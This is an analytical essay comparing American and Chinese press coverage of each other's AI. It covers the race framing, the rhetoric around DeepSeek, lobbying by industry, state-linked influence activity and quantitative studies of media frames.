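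People's Daily Online also stops short of Frei's "bad faith model". It credits Trump with constructive talks and blames others in America for undermining them. Bad faith appears more clearly when the rival does something apparently generous. The *Examiner* article treated free Chinese models as a trap, and the *Global Times* treated Dario Amodei's call to slow AI as a way to protect Anthropic's profits. Both writers assumed that an act with a public benefit must have a hostile purpose, which is probably the best example of mirroring in the AI coverage.

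In *Tech Powerhouse or Tech Threat?*, Liu (2025) compared 215 *China Daily* articles and 133 *New York Times* articles on science and technology in China. The study used the appraisal framework, a linguistic scheme for classifying the words writers use to evaluate people and things. Coverage in *China Daily* was overwhelmingly positive and stressed the value of Chinese research and the skill of Chinese scientists. Coverage in *The New York Times* was mixed. Its reporters described Chinese high technology as powerful, determined and useful, but also as unethical, worrying and full of shortcomings.

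Liu's comparison covers only one side of the mutual portrayal, since *China Daily* and *The New York Times* were both writing about China. Testing the other side would require examining how the two newspapers write about American science. *The New York Times* might be divided about that as well, in which case its criticism of China would owe less to rivalry than it appears to. *China Daily*'s praise is less surprising because it is a state newspaper written for foreigners.

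The two presses also differ in how openly they talk about rivalry. Tan and Li's *In AI race vs US, China eyes victory in lower prices*, published in *The Washington Post*, reported that Chinese AI leaders increasingly thought they were running a different race from the Americans. Despite this evidence that the two sides wanted different things, the article describes a contest. It opens with "the competition for global dominance," and its headline raises the possibility of a Chinese victory.

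*World does not want 'AI Iron Curtain', China's Communist Party mouthpiece says* (Tian, 2026) covers a *People's Daily* commentary that called AI a "new frontier" for Chinese cooperation with the United States. The commentary offers cooperation but also blames the United States for the "iron curtain" in the headline. Lupano likewise found a *People's Daily* commentary denying that China sought technological dominance. American articles about the race usually identify who is competing and who is ahead, while Chinese party commentary more often portrays the United States as the only country racing.

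### The morals of 8,924 articles

*The Many Morals of AI* (Piper and Pearman, 2026) provides the most detailed quantitative comparison. It examines the lesson a reader would take from an article, as distinct from the article's topic or frame. Piper and Pearman collected 48,201 articles containing "AI" or "artificial intelligence" from 12 English-language newspapers and broadcasters in North America, China, India and the Middle East, covering 1 January 2022 to 9 September 2024. Many of these only mentioned AI, and some were about the airline Air India, so they asked the language model GPT-4o to name each article's three central topics and kept the 8,924 articles for which AI was one of them. For comparison, they also drew 1,000 rejected articles from each region.

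Piper and Pearman next gave every article to two models, GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, and asked for the moral of the story in one sentence. The models then reduced that sentence to at most three keywords. An article about a chatbot that leaked private messages, for example, might yield the moral that companies should protect people before rushing out a product, and the keywords "privacy" and "responsibility". Because wording can change a model's answer, the researchers wrote eight versions of the question and chose one at random for each article.

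The caution group contains 13 of the keywords, including "risk", "ethics" and "safety", and the innovation group contains ten others, including "progress", "growth" and "opportunity". North American articles leaned towards words such as "skepticism", "exploitation" and "greed", and away from "collaboration", "cooperation" and "community". They also leaned away from "competitiveness", which is surprising if American coverage is focused heavily on a race. Perhaps stories about the race were too small a part of all AI coverage to show up, or the models assigned them other morals, such as security.

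In a sample of 100 articles, human readers judged at least 96% of GPT-4o's keywords and 82% of Gemini's to be moderately relevant or better, though a keyword can be relevant without being the lesson most readers would draw. The two models often produced different keywords. GPT-4o's odds of giving an article a cautionary keyword were about half of Gemini's, a difference roughly as large as the one between the Chinese and North American papers. Because both models processed every article, the difference between models does not distort the comparison between regions, but it does make any single percentage hard to interpret.

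Cautionary morals were 15.1 percentage points more common in North American articles than in those from elsewhere. To test whether this reflected particular worry about AI or a general tendency to report bad news, Piper and Pearman had the models label each article as positive, neutral or negative, and compared articles with the same label. The gap fell to 5.0 points, and stayed between 3.9 and 6.3 when they left out each newspaper in turn.

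The regions differ in a way those averages don't show. The study's appendix gives separate coefficients for each region on the log-odds scale, which is used for yes-or-no outcomes. Zero means no difference from North America, and the coefficients can be converted into approximate percentage-point gaps.

| Region compared with North America | Log-odds before adjustment | Log-odds after | Gap before, in points | Gap after, in points |
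|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | −0.780 | −0.430 | 19 | 9 |
| India | −0.663 | −0.240 | 16 | 5 |
| Middle East | −0.454 | −0.019 | 11 | less than 1 |

After accounting for tone, the gap in cautionary coverage of AI disappears for the Middle East and shrinks by about two-thirds for India, but only halves for China. Tone therefore explains less of the gap for Chinese papers than for those in the other two places.

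North American articles about AI had a 33.1% chance of being labeled negative, compared with 40.8% for articles on other subjects. For the Chinese papers, the coefficients give a chance of about 13% for AI articles and about 24% for the others. The difference was larger in the Chinese papers, which were about half as likely to be negative about AI as about other subjects. They appear to give AI special treatment, perhaps because the government regards it as a source of growth, but the difference could also come from which AI stories editors choose to run.

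One problem with the adjustment is that the questions in Piper and Pearman's appendix are about how an article represents AI, not its general mood. An article that represents AI negatively will tend to have a cautionary moral, so part of the fall from 15.1 to 5.0 points may only show that two descriptions of the same article agree. The argument for a general habit of negativity therefore depends on the 4,000 comparison articles. If the models were given the same question about those, they were labeling the portrayal of AI in articles that barely mentioned it, and it is unclear what a "negative" label meant. Piper and Pearman also warn that their analysis cannot establish that tone causes the difference in morals.

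The regional labels are also broader than the sets of newspapers they describe. The "China" group consists of 986 articles about AI from the *South China Morning Post*, a Hong Kong paper, and 700 from *China Daily*, both in English. The "North American" group includes 2,403 articles from *The New York Times*, *The Wall Street Journal* and *The Washington Post*, and 429 from *The Globe and Mail*, a Canadian paper. Leaving out the Canadian articles would probably change little, since no single newspaper moved the adjusted gap by much. The "China" label is the bigger problem, because more than half of its articles come from the Hong Kong paper.

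The study also ends four months before DeepSeek released R1, so it cannot show how either press wrote after that.

Piper and Pearman's study does not measure how the two countries portray each other, because it did not record whom an article blamed. Its cautionary keywords include "security", "fairness" and "justice". An American article that called Chinese chatbots a danger to national security would probably count as caution, and so would a *China Daily* editorial that called chip controls unjust. The study would therefore count two hostile portrayals as agreement if they mirrored each other.

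### Other languages and larger samples

*Global news media coverage of artificial intelligence* (Ittefaq and colleagues, 2025) had already compared 12 countries and, according to Piper and Pearman, found that North American news was more negative about AI than news from other regions. Piper and Pearman describe it as the only earlier large comparison across cultures. Like most computational work on the subject, it used software that sorts articles by the words they contain, a method they consider unreliable and unable to capture the point of a story. The two studies used different methods and reached similar results, which makes the difference in tone more credible. But average sentiment by country only measures how journalists feel about the technology.

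English-language samples might exaggerate how positive the Chinese press is. *A computational mapping of global digital discourse on ChatGPT* partly tests this with 141,509 articles in more than 100 languages from the two years after ChatGPT's release. It found more positive coverage in South and East Asia and more scepticism about regulation in Western media. The East Asian figure includes Japan and South Korea, which have independent newspapers, so Chinese censorship alone cannot explain the contrast.

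Coverage for readers in China may also differ from coverage for foreign readers in more than tone. Zhang and Shaw's *Xi–Biden Summit coverage* compares how the *People's Daily* and *China Daily* presented the leaders' November 2023 meeting to readers at home and abroad. The subject was diplomacy, but the reason for comparing the papers also applies to AI. Lupano found that official writers were calmer when addressing readers at home than readers abroad, but the *Global Times* was harsher about Anthropic in Chinese than in English. A study that uses only *China Daily* cannot show which pattern is more common.

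Most studies that use Chinese-language news have not examined how closely the two countries' portrayals of each other's AI match. *Buzz Across Borders* compared 30,061 Chinese news items about ChatGPT with 71,457 English-language items from around the world, along with more than a million social media posts. The amount of discussion in the global news influenced the amount in the Chinese news, and similar portrayals may arise when one country's press responds to the other's. But Chinese outlets focused on different topics. An earlier, smaller study, *Constructing Artificial Intelligence in Newspaper*, also found that American and Chinese news emphasised different areas of AI.

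Some of the similarity between American and Chinese articles may come from a vocabulary that newspapers in many countries share, and that has little to do with how the two countries see each other. *Weapon, wonder or both?* (Freie Universität Berlin, 2026) summarises a study by Bárbara Mota of 6,829 articles published between 2010 and 2024 in 12 major newspapers, six in richer countries and six in poorer ones. Mota found that coverage of AI and politics grew more than sixfold in the two years after ChatGPT's release. The rivalry between the United States and China was one of its main themes, and journalists often described it in terms of a race, strategic competition and national security. This explanation assumes that the language of the race appears in newspapers across both groups of countries.

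The regions seem more alike when researchers look only at articles about harm. Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, examined 16,312 English-language articles from 27 countries that reported negative effects of AI. In every region the most common category was harm to society, such as lost jobs and election deception, followed by legal and rights problems such as privacy and bias. Asian coverage gave legal and rights problems less attention than any other region, at 29.5% of articles compared with 32.9% overall. The difference is small, and "Asia" covers far more than China, but it fits Nguyen and Hekman's finding that the American newspaper was more critical. The study did not count accusations between countries.

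None of the comparisons described here measures how many American and Chinese articles about the other country's AI accuse that country of theft, domination or bad faith. To do that, researchers would have to apply the same rules to both sets of articles and count the ones that make such accusations.

### Room to disagree

A content analysis of published articles also doesn't measure what journalists were free to publish. In the United States, writers can attack the race frame itself, as one has in *Transformer*. Pascal and Hwang (2019) did so earlier in *Foreign Policy*, responding to Andrew Yang, a presidential candidate who had said that America might be losing an AI arms race to China. They agreed that China's strengths were a serious concern but called the arms race frame "both wrong and counterproductive", and recommended a mixture of competition and cooperation. Even their dissent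 appealed to national advantage, since they argued that this mixture would serve American interests better.

The *People's Daily* does not give critics a comparable role. Lingua Sinica, a publication about Chinese-language media, describes it as more a platform for political signalling than a place for news or discussion. Xi Jinping appeared in close to 600 of its headlines in 2025, more than three times as many as Li Qiang, the premier and second-ranking official. If its AI coverage contains no objections to Party policy, that reflects the Party's message and does not show whether Chinese journalists agree with the policy.

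Writers elsewhere in the Chinese press do disagree. The commentator on Huxiu, for example, blamed China's own AI companies for relying on rented American chips. But that writer accepted the goal of independence and criticised the industry for being slow to reach it. For a Chinese journalist, it would be much riskier to write that American controls were a reasonable response to Chinese military ambitions. American journalists are free to publish the equivalent about their own country, and a few do.

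This difference in editorial freedom does not prove that the published portrayals differ, since American reporters could be free to reject the race frame and still mostly choose it. But it does affect what a match would mean. If the two presses printed identical accusations, the American ones would come from many editors' choices, while the Chinese ones could come from a single instruction.

### How good a mirror

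The evidence that the two portrayals mirror each other is mainly in the motives they attribute to the other country. Writers on both sides accuse the other country of wanting to dominate AI and of using talk of openness or safety to disguise self-interest. They see their own country's restrictions as protection and the other's as aggression. Guo and colleagues found enough of this in *The New York Times* and *China Daily* to call the process mutual, even though one is a privately owned American paper and the other a Chinese state paper, which should have made a resemblance less likely. One could also argue that differences in tone don't matter here, because the same accusation can be made cheerfully or gloomily.

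The central complaints differ, however, with American writers mostly accusing Chinese companies of taking something and Chinese writers mostly accusing the American government of withholding something. The two presses also differ in how much they praise and criticise their own countries, and Chinese outlets are far more likely than American ones to present cooperation as their own country's policy.

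Another reason for doubt is that when Chinese editorials in English repeat American accusations with the names reversed, they may be using a debating tactic. *China Daily* and the English edition of the *Global Times* exist to answer foreign criticism, and their writers read the American press closely. Bronfenbrenner, by contrast, heard the same beliefs from ordinary people in two countries who had little contact with each other. Such an editorial would be much better evidence of a mirror image if it appeared in Chinese, for readers who had never seen the American original.

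The case that the two portrayals strictly mirror each other is weaker than the case against it. The evidence supports a narrower claim, that the two presses suspect each other of similar motives but accuse each other of different acts. Frei's double standard fits the coverage of export controls better than a mirror does. Differences in tone are well supported for AI in general, although Piper and Pearman's figures leave open how much of the gap between American and Chinese papers comes from general habits of journalism. Whether accusations carry equal weight on both sides remains untested. A count of Chinese-language and American articles since January 2025 could change the conclusion, particularly if it showed that the Chinese party press accuses American laboratories of theft as often as American papers accuse Chinese ones.

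## Who supplies the race frame, and how each press reuses the other's words

Much of the language the two presses use about each other's AI comes from outside journalism. In the United States it comes from company executives, lobby groups and officials, and in China mostly from the Communist Party and the government. Once an outlet publishes it, writers in the other country often quote it for their own purposes.

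### American companies, lobbyists and officials

Companies were the most common source of the race frame in the American articles that Xie and Jiang counted. In May 2026 the journalist Yi-Ling Liu described in Transformer what such companies hoped to gain, drawing on a forthcoming paper she wrote with the Cambridge AI risk researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Transformer editor Shakeel Hashim and Coleman Snell. The four trace how the technology industry used the race with China to argue for export controls, military partnerships and lighter regulation.

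The argument often appeared when lawmakers threatened to regulate. In 2018, when senators questioned Mark Zuckerberg about Facebook's handling of personal data, he told them that restricting American work on facial recognition would mean falling behind Chinese competitors. His prepared notes also warned that breaking up Facebook would strengthen Chinese companies, according to *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), a critique of the deregulation argument.

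In 2024 California considered SB 1047, a bill that would have required companies to safety-test their most powerful models before release. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website, stopsb1047.com, which urged Californians to contact their representatives and warned that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". In 2025 the American Edge Project, a lobby group that Meta funds, ran television and Facebook advertisements about the race. Two critics of the race idea noted on the legal site Lawfare that supporters of a moratorium on state AI laws made much the same argument in their own advertisements.

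OpenAI's submission to the Trump administration's AI Action Plan mentioned China more than 30 times and, by Liu's account, invoked it in every policy proposal. OpenAI cited the need to beat China as a reason to build data centres faster, to use more AI in government and to relax copyright limits on training data. Liu also recalls a *New Yorker* report that Sam Altman told American intelligence officials in 2017 that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in public money to keep up. One official concluded it was a sales pitch.

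Other companies had products to sell to the military. Alexandr Wang's newspaper advertisement about the "AI War" included a code linking to a letter with a five-point plan for winning it. His company, Scale AI, had won a $249 million deal with the Defense Department in 2022, and Wang had told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States.

Some of these messages reach readers as advertising and others as news. Axios held an AI conference in September 2025 and reported the speakers' disagreements in *Race with China divides AI leaders, policymakers* (2025). Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, said that selling advanced chips to China was "mortgaging our future as a country". Lisa Su, who runs the chipmaker AMD, wanted some sales so that other countries would build on American technology. Senator Ted Cruz put beating China ahead of regulation. The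 speakers accepted that there was a race and disagreed about how to win it. The two executives' positions also suited their companies, since Anthropic competes with Chinese laboratories and AMD sells chips.

Politicians also raise China without prompting from companies. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), an analysis of Senate hearings on AI in 2023 and 2024, finds that both senators and executives contrasted American values with Chinese ones. Senator Chris Coons suggested that AI built on values such as open markets could guard against the spread of the "Chinese system". The executive branch also promotes accusations of theft. According to GMA News' *US State Dept orders global warning about alleged China AI thefts*, Reuters saw a State Department cable in April 2026 that ordered a worldwide effort to draw attention to alleged copying by DeepSeek and other Chinese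 companies.

### Do the speakers believe it?

Liu criticises the race story and quotes Ó hÉigeartaigh, who calls the idea of a race to decisive advantage a "dangerous fiction". Liu discloses that Transformer's main funder, Coefficient Giving, also funds the centre where Liu is a resident journalist. Liu lists RAND and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University among the institutions that appear to have shaped the Biden administration's thinking. Coefficient Giving funded both under its former name, Open Philanthropy, and once gave OpenAI $30 million. Because the foundation has funded people on both sides of the argument, its funding is a poor guide to the article's bias.

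The critics are also a smaller group than the number of citations suggests. Before the 2024 election, Responsible Statecraft, a magazine that favours a more restrained foreign policy, quoted Hashim as saying that experienced lobbyists talk about China "because it works". In October 2026, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* cited Ó hÉigeartaigh's conclusion that US-associated actors had constructed and promoted almost all of the story that China is racing to superintelligence. Neither is independent confirmation of Liu's article, because Hashim and Ó hÉigeartaigh are two of Liu's three co-authors.

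Many of the people who warn about China probably mean it, and Liu concedes that some are "true believers with legitimate concerns". At a 2026 hearing, John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on China, said that America could not risk a future in which Beijing dominated AI. AEI's *AI Competition with China Continues to Heat Up* reports that Dmitri Alperovitch, who runs a security think tank, told the same hearing that the stakes "could not be higher". Jason Matheny, one of the officials behind Biden's chip controls, had earlier studied existential risk at Oxford, which suggests that his concern is sincere.

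A participant in Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI race?* described the race in America as something of a rationalisation that comes after a policy, but added that some people on both sides truly see a race. Someone can both fear China and profit from saying so. The stronger evidence for Liu's view is that people use the argument for so many purposes. Fear of Chinese power could lead a company to want more data centres, but it explains less well why the same company would cite China in a dispute over copyright. Whether the speakers are sincere also doesn't settle whether China is racing.

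Ó hÉigeartaigh's conclusion applies to a race to superintelligence, but Chinese officials have long described AI as a field of rivalry in a looser sense. The State Council's 2017 plan, quoted in China Media Project's *Guided Intelligence*, called AI "a new focus of international competition". Readers can seldom tell which of the two an American headline about "the AI race" refers to.

### How official wording reaches Chinese outlets

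Party officials shape coverage partly by telling editors what to leave out. *Minitrue Plus Five* (2025), from the website China Digital Times, reproduces a leaked instruction from January 2020 about an attack on medical staff. It told outlets to follow information from the authorities, play the story down and avoid hype. Officials sometimes give such orders by telephone or in person, so a leaked text may not be exact, and some orders apply only to one region or type of outlet. This instruction did not concern AI and is only an example of the form such orders take.

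In AI coverage, official influence is easier to see in repeated phrases. On 21 February 2025 Xinhua (2025) published an English article on DeepSeek's first month of fame. Its writer called the open release of R1 "consistent with" China's Global AI Governance Initiative, a set of principles that Xi Jinping proposed in 2023, and quoted the initiative's passage on open-source terms. Xinhua did not claim that DeepSeek had acted on the initiative, but a reader could easily conclude that a private company's decision was an example of state policy.

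The July 2026 People's Daily Online article that rejected the Sputnik comparison also listed the "core principles that define the essence of the DeepSeek ethos", largely by quoting Xi. One quotation is from a 2022 speech, given a year before DeepSeek existed. A Gansu provincial government website reposted the article, which is a common way for articles from party media to spread.

An argument sometimes appears in the Chinese press before a senior official makes it. In early February 2025 a *Global Times* editorial argued that American restrictions had pushed Chinese engineers to innovate. About a month later the foreign minister, Wang Yi, told a press conference, "Where there is blockade, there is breakthrough." GZERO Media's *How DeepSeek changed China's AI ambitions* reports the remark, along with Wang's comparison of Chinese science to Nezha, a hero of Chinese myth and the subject of that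 winter's hit film. The newspaper and the minister may both have been drawing on the older official theme of self-reliance.

Commercial outlets can interview businesspeople and criticise products. Viola Zhou of Rest of World told the Columbia Journalism Review that Chinese entrepreneurs are less nervous with domestic outlets because their words will not end up sounding critical of the authorities. This lets reporters get detailed interviews, within limits. In February, Xinmin Weekly (2025), a magazine from a state-owned publishing group in Shanghai, complained that DeepSeek's chatbot invented people and events, which its reporter had to spend a long time checking. The same article described the American technology barrier as crumbling.

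### Marc Andreessen's praise

The investor Marc Andreessen, whose firm had paid for the website against SB 1047, once wrote that the greatest risk of AI was that China would win global dominance. But on 24 January 2025 he posted on X that R1 was "one of the most amazing and impressive breakthroughs I've ever seen" and, because it was open source, "a profound gift to the world". NE Herald's *DeepSeek Chinese AI chatbot pushes American stock market into chaos* reproduces the whole post. On 26 January he made the Sputnik comparison, which a Fortune headline presented as a warning.

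Chinese outlets repeated the American praise. Yicai's *Chinese AI Startup DeepSeek's Open-Source LLM Gets High Praise in Silicon Valley* appeared on 27 January, before American markets opened and Nvidia's shares fell sharply. On 31 January Xinhua (2025) published an explanatory article whose outside judgements of DeepSeek all came from people or companies based in America, including Andreessen, Microsoft's Satya Nadella and the investment bank Morgan Stanley. Foreign readers are less likely to discount praise for a Chinese company when it comes from Microsoft than when it comes from a Chinese state agency.

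Xinhua shortened Andreessen's post to "one of the most amazing breakthroughs" and left out his remark about Sputnik. It also left out his line about a gift to the world, even though that would have suited Xinhua's message. It then attributed to him a sentence calling DeepSeek's cost "a stark contrast to the hundreds of millions, if not billions" that American companies spend. Three days earlier the Indian news agency ANI, citing CNN, had used those words as its own description in an article carried by The Tribune, *DeepSeek's R1*. In ANI's text the sentence comes straight after Andreessen's remark about Sputnik, so a Xinhua writer probably mistook a reporter's comment for part of the quotation.

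American outlets reported the celebration in China. Bloomberg's *Chinese Cheer DeepSeek as Tech Victory in Face of US Curbs* opened with Andreessen's phrase, then quoted Hu Xijin, the former *Global Times* editor, who wrote on Weibo that DeepSeek had shaken "the myth of America's invincibility in high tech". The New York Times' *Inside China, DeepSeek Provides a National Mic Drop Moment* reported that Chinese social media users called the moment Silicon Valley's "darkest hour", a phrase associated with Winston Churchill.

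Specialist publications presented Chinese boasts, meant for domestic readers or for foreigners whom Beijing hoped to impress, as evidence of a security threat. Defense One (2025), a news site about the American military, argued that the Party's strategy appeared to be working, quoting Hu on the failure of sanctions and citing a *China Daily* figure for the growth of domestic AI components, from 19% to 64%. In March the Middle East Media Research Institute (MEMRI), an American group that translates foreign media, issued a press release, *Chinese Media Praises Chinese AI Company DeepSeek* (2025), whose full headline included a claim that American military dominance had cracked.

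Andreessen's own firm used the Sputnik comparison in yet another way. *Why DeepSeek Is a Gift to the American People*, by Rampell (2025), a partner at the firm, appeared on the same day as Xinhua's article. It retold how Sputnik had frightened America into a crash programme that put men on the moon. Andreessen had called DeepSeek a gift to the world, while Rampell's title called it a gift to Americans. The Chinese replies came later, from *China Daily* in February and from People's Daily Online in 2026. The 2026 article did not mention that Andreessen, who made the comparison famous, had begun by praising DeepSeek.

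Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, posted that open-source models were surpassing proprietary ones, to correct people who thought China was surpassing the United States. Yicai quoted the sentence under his name. Xinhua's article of 21 February presented almost the same words as the greatest lesson of DeepSeek's success without crediting him, although it credited him for another line. Chinese outlets kept closer to his point than most American headlines did, perhaps because his point also suited them.

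Xinmin Weekly cited Alexandr Wang to support the claim that America's carefully built barriers were failing, even though he had been telling Washington how to win the AI race a month earlier. It attributed to him a social media post to the effect that DeepSeek marked a new era of efficiency in that race.

### Liang Wenfeng's complaint

American outlets also quote the Chinese press. Fortune's (2025) guide to DeepSeek reported that founder Liang Wenfeng had told the Chinese business site 36Kr that American limits on chips were DeepSeek's main bottleneck. Liang was well placed to know, and his remark contradicts, or at least complicates, the official line that blockades produce breakthroughs.

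American supporters of chip controls found Liang's complaint about the chip ban very useful. In a debate at Johns Hopkins University, reported by IT Brief New Zealand, Lindsay Gorman of the German Marshall Fund, a think tank, argued that controls could give the United States a real advantage and quoted Liang: "Bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem." Gorman represented Liang's statement fairly, though a founder who wants better chips may have a reason to stress how much the ban hurts.

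Xinhua also quoted Liang in its 31 January article, but on openness: "We won't choose closed-source." That line seems to come from the same 36Kr interview, so each side apparently quoted the part that supported its case. Xinhua's writer did not mention the chip restrictions, and Gorman, who was arguing about hardware, did not need the line about open source.

CGTN similarly used Americans to answer the accusations of theft, citing two Georgetown analysts, John Bansemer and Kyle Miller, for the view that chip controls had forced Chinese researchers to innovate. Both worked at CSET, the centre that Liu names as an early influence on those controls.

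### State-linked accounts and DeepSeek

The research firm Graphika found that Chinese diplomats, embassies and state media amplified coverage of DeepSeek's release in January 2025 and promoted the idea that DeepSeek challenged American dominance. They posted on X, Facebook and Instagram as well as on the Chinese services Weibo and Toutiao. The Pakistani newspaper Business Recorder carried Reuters' story on the report as *Chinese state-linked accounts hyped DeepSeek AI launch ahead of US stock rout*.

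Most of this was open publicity. The covert element was a video on a YouTube channel whose activity, according to Graphika, resembled Shadow Play, an influence campaign of at least 30 channels that the Australian Strategic Policy Institute identified in 2023. The resemblance does not establish that the same people ran both.

Graphika saw a small rise in discussion of DeepSeek on X just after the release on 20 January, and a much larger one that began on Friday 24 January and grew over the weekend. Andreessen's first post also came that Friday, when DeepSeek's app was climbing the American download charts. The timing therefore does not show how much of the discussion was due to Chinese officials and how much American investors and ordinary users would have generated without them. Reuters did not report an estimate of how many people the state-linked accounts reached.

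Headlines blurred the difference between timing and cause. Reuters wrote that the accounts had promoted the launch "ahead of" the fall in share prices, which is accurate about the order of events but could lead readers to infer that one caused the other. Benzinga, a site for investors, claimed in the headline of *DeepSeek's AI Model Shook Wall Street* that the accounts "Helped Fan The Flames". Graphika's intelligence chief, Jack Stubbs, also described the finding in terms of a race to develop the most advanced AI. His firm sells subscriptions to a feed on Chinese state influence, so it has a commercial interest in the subject, although that does not make its observations wrong.

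OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (June 2026) reported that the company had banned two groups of accounts, probably from China, that used ChatGPT to write comments and draw cartoons. One group blamed data centres for rising electricity prices, and the other attacked American tariffs. OpenAI found no evidence that the campaign had spread meaningfully beyond its own activity. Axios' *China-linked operatives used ChatGPT to influence data centers debate* (2026) also reported that the campaigns did not appear to have worked.

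A few weeks later Rosen (2026), in *How China Is Meddling in America’s AI Debate*, called China an "extraordinarily influential force" in the same debate, citing OpenAI's report. Liu's article records that in the spring, before OpenAI's report, the head of the American Edge Project had accused Chinese propagandists of a coordinated push to stop Americans building data centres. OpenAI itself needs data centres, and its report described them as a foundation of American technological leadership.

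### Repetition or escalation?

There is strong evidence that each press reuses the other's words, because anyone can compare the texts. There is also reasonable evidence that coverage in one country prompts coverage in the other. ChinaTalk's *DeepSeek the View from China* observed that Chinese state media and industry leaders celebrated especially after English-language reports praised DeepSeek's model, and *Buzz Across Borders* found that global news similarly influenced Chinese news about ChatGPT.

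Escalation is a stronger claim, since it requires each reply to be more hostile than the remark it answers. Yujia He and Richard Heeks reviewed the literature on an "AI cold war" and report the criticism that this story creates self-reinforcing militarisation. That criticism is an argument, so a measurement of news coverage would have to come from elsewhere.

American accusations of theft grew harsher from OpenAI's complaint in January 2025 to the State Department's cable in April 2026 and the agencies' joint advisory that September. But American companies had meanwhile made new and more detailed allegations, and Chinese laboratories had released much better models, so officials had reasons to speak more harshly even without any boasting in Chinese newspapers. Chinese replies mostly repeated earlier ones, as when the *Global Times* reused its February 2025 arguments in October 2026.

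Some of the exchange was conciliatory. On 5 February 2025, Tsui and Xiong (2025) of Xinhua quoted experts in *DeepSeek a "net positive" for U.S. businesses, tech communities* who thought that American start-ups would benefit from cheaper models. The *Global Times* wrote the same day that the American fence had failed.

Boasting can even lead the other side to loosen its restrictions. In Transformer's *Don't fall for China's chip propaganda*, the writer suspected that Chinese claims not to need Nvidia's H20, a weakened chip that Washington allowed the company to export at the time, were a bargaining tactic before trade talks. If American officials believed the claims, they might approve a better chip to keep Chinese customers loyal. The tactic seemed to the writer to be working on David Sacks, who saw Chinese dependence on American hardware as a way to win the race.

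## Whether race framing crowds out shared risk and cooperation

Critics of the race frame often argue that it crowds out the idea that advanced AI could endanger everyone, meaning that as the race frame grows, the shared danger gets less space or weight. This can happen inside an article, when a reporter sets up a story as a contest and leaves out the shared danger or saves it for the last paragraph. It can also happen across an outlet's coverage, when editors run more stories about the race and fewer about the danger. Either can happen without the other. If a newspaper printed many stories on each subject but never mixed them, its individual articles would seem to show crowding out, but its regular readers would still see both frames.

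### How to test for crowding out

Suppose, with invented numbers, that researchers code 1,000 articles about AI and find the race frame in 400 and the shared-risk frame in 100. If the frames were unrelated, the race frame would appear in 40% of the shared-risk articles, as it does in the whole set, so about 40 articles would contain both. Finding only 15 would be evidence that race framing crowds out shared risk within articles, while finding 60 would be evidence against this, because writers who used one frame would be more likely than usual to use the other. Either result would be unlikely to occur by chance. For 60 articles, χ² is about 18.5, and anything above 3.8 is significant in a table of this size.

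The answer depends heavily on which articles go into the 1,000. If half of them are earnings reports and product announcements that use neither frame, all the race and shared-risk articles fall among the other 500. Since 80% of those 500 use the race frame, chance predicts that 80 of the 100 shared-risk articles would use it too. Only 60 do, which would be evidence for crowding out. A fair comparison includes only articles that could have used either frame, such as those about AI policy, and researchers should choose them before seeing the results.

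Writers also mention frames to attack them. Critics of the race frame often point to shared risk, so a search for race words will find many articles that contain both frames but support only one. A coder who only marks whether each frame appears would also record the two as equal in a story that has the race in its headline and ten of its paragraphs but the danger in only one sentence.

Testing whether race framing crowds out shared risk across an outlet's whole coverage requires figures for at least two periods. Suppose that a newspaper published 500 articles about AI in one year, 100 with the race frame and 75 with the shared-risk frame. The next year it published 1,000, 400 with the race frame and 100 with the shared-risk frame. The shared-risk frame fell from 15% of articles to 10%, but the number of articles using it rose by a third. The fall in share matters more on a front page, which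 has room for only a few stories, than on a website. Tracking an unrelated subject, such as AI and jobs, would also help. If its share also fell by a third, the decline would not be specific to shared risk.

### The Georgetown counts, 2012 to 2020

Researchers at Georgetown's CSET counted frames in AI coverage twice before ChatGPT's release. For *Mainframes* (2020), they searched more than 4,000 English-language articles that Reuters, Defense One and *Foreign Affairs* published between 2012 and 2019. The number of articles that framed AI as a competition grew, but their share of all AI articles peaked in 2015. Most writers used the frame to explain the state of the world, while a growing share used it to call for change or criticised the frame itself.

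In *Contending Frames*, Imbrie, Gelles and colleagues (2021) then searched a much larger set of American news sources in the LexisNexis database. They found 125,567 articles from 2012 to 2020 that mentioned AI, and looked for four frames in them. "Competition" is their name for the race frame. "Killer robots" is about weapons that choose their own targets, "world without work" is about machines replacing workers, and "economic gold rush" is about the wealth AI might create.

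| Frame | Articles, 2012–2020 | Articles in 2020 alone | Share of AI articles in 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition | 1,702 | 728 | 1.3% |
| World without work | 688 | 301 | 0.5% |
| Economic gold rush | 670 | 337 | 0.6% |
| Killer robots | 480 | 96 | 0.2% |

"Killer robots" is the closest of the four frames to shared risk, since its search terms included "threat to humanity", "human control" and "existential risk". But most of the terms were about weapons and the laws of war, so an article about a laboratory losing control of a model would count only if it contained one of these phrases.

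The search for competition was also stricter than the search for killer robots. It looked for a term such as "arms race" or "rivalry" within 20 characters of a mention of AI, so it would catch "AI arms race" but miss a sentence about China overtaking America in artificial intelligence. Most killer-robots phrases could appear anywhere in an article that mentioned AI. This difference probably makes the race frame look rarer than it was. But the competition frame also included rivalry between companies. AI companies made up 36% of the organisations mentioned in the competition articles, and foreign governments 1%.

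Fewer than 3% of the articles used any of the four frames. Many of the others were financial reports, advertisements or articles that mentioned AI in passing. Imbrie and colleagues checked a sample of 250 articles and found six in which the search had missed a frame. At that rate, the search would have missed about 2,900 articles in all, nearly as many as the 3,207 it found. Even so, the great majority of coverage used none of the frames, so the race frame could have grown a great deal in those years without displacing anything.

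PR Newswire, which distributes companies' press releases, ran the most articles with the competition frame, 380. But it supplied 28% of all the AI articles and 22% of those with the competition frame, so its press releases used the frame a little less often than other articles did. Newspapers and magazines varied widely. *Forbes* had 230 articles on competition and 43 on killer robots, while *The New York Times* had 105 on competition and 121 on killer robots. *Slate* and *The Christian Science Monitor* also had more on killer robots than on competition.

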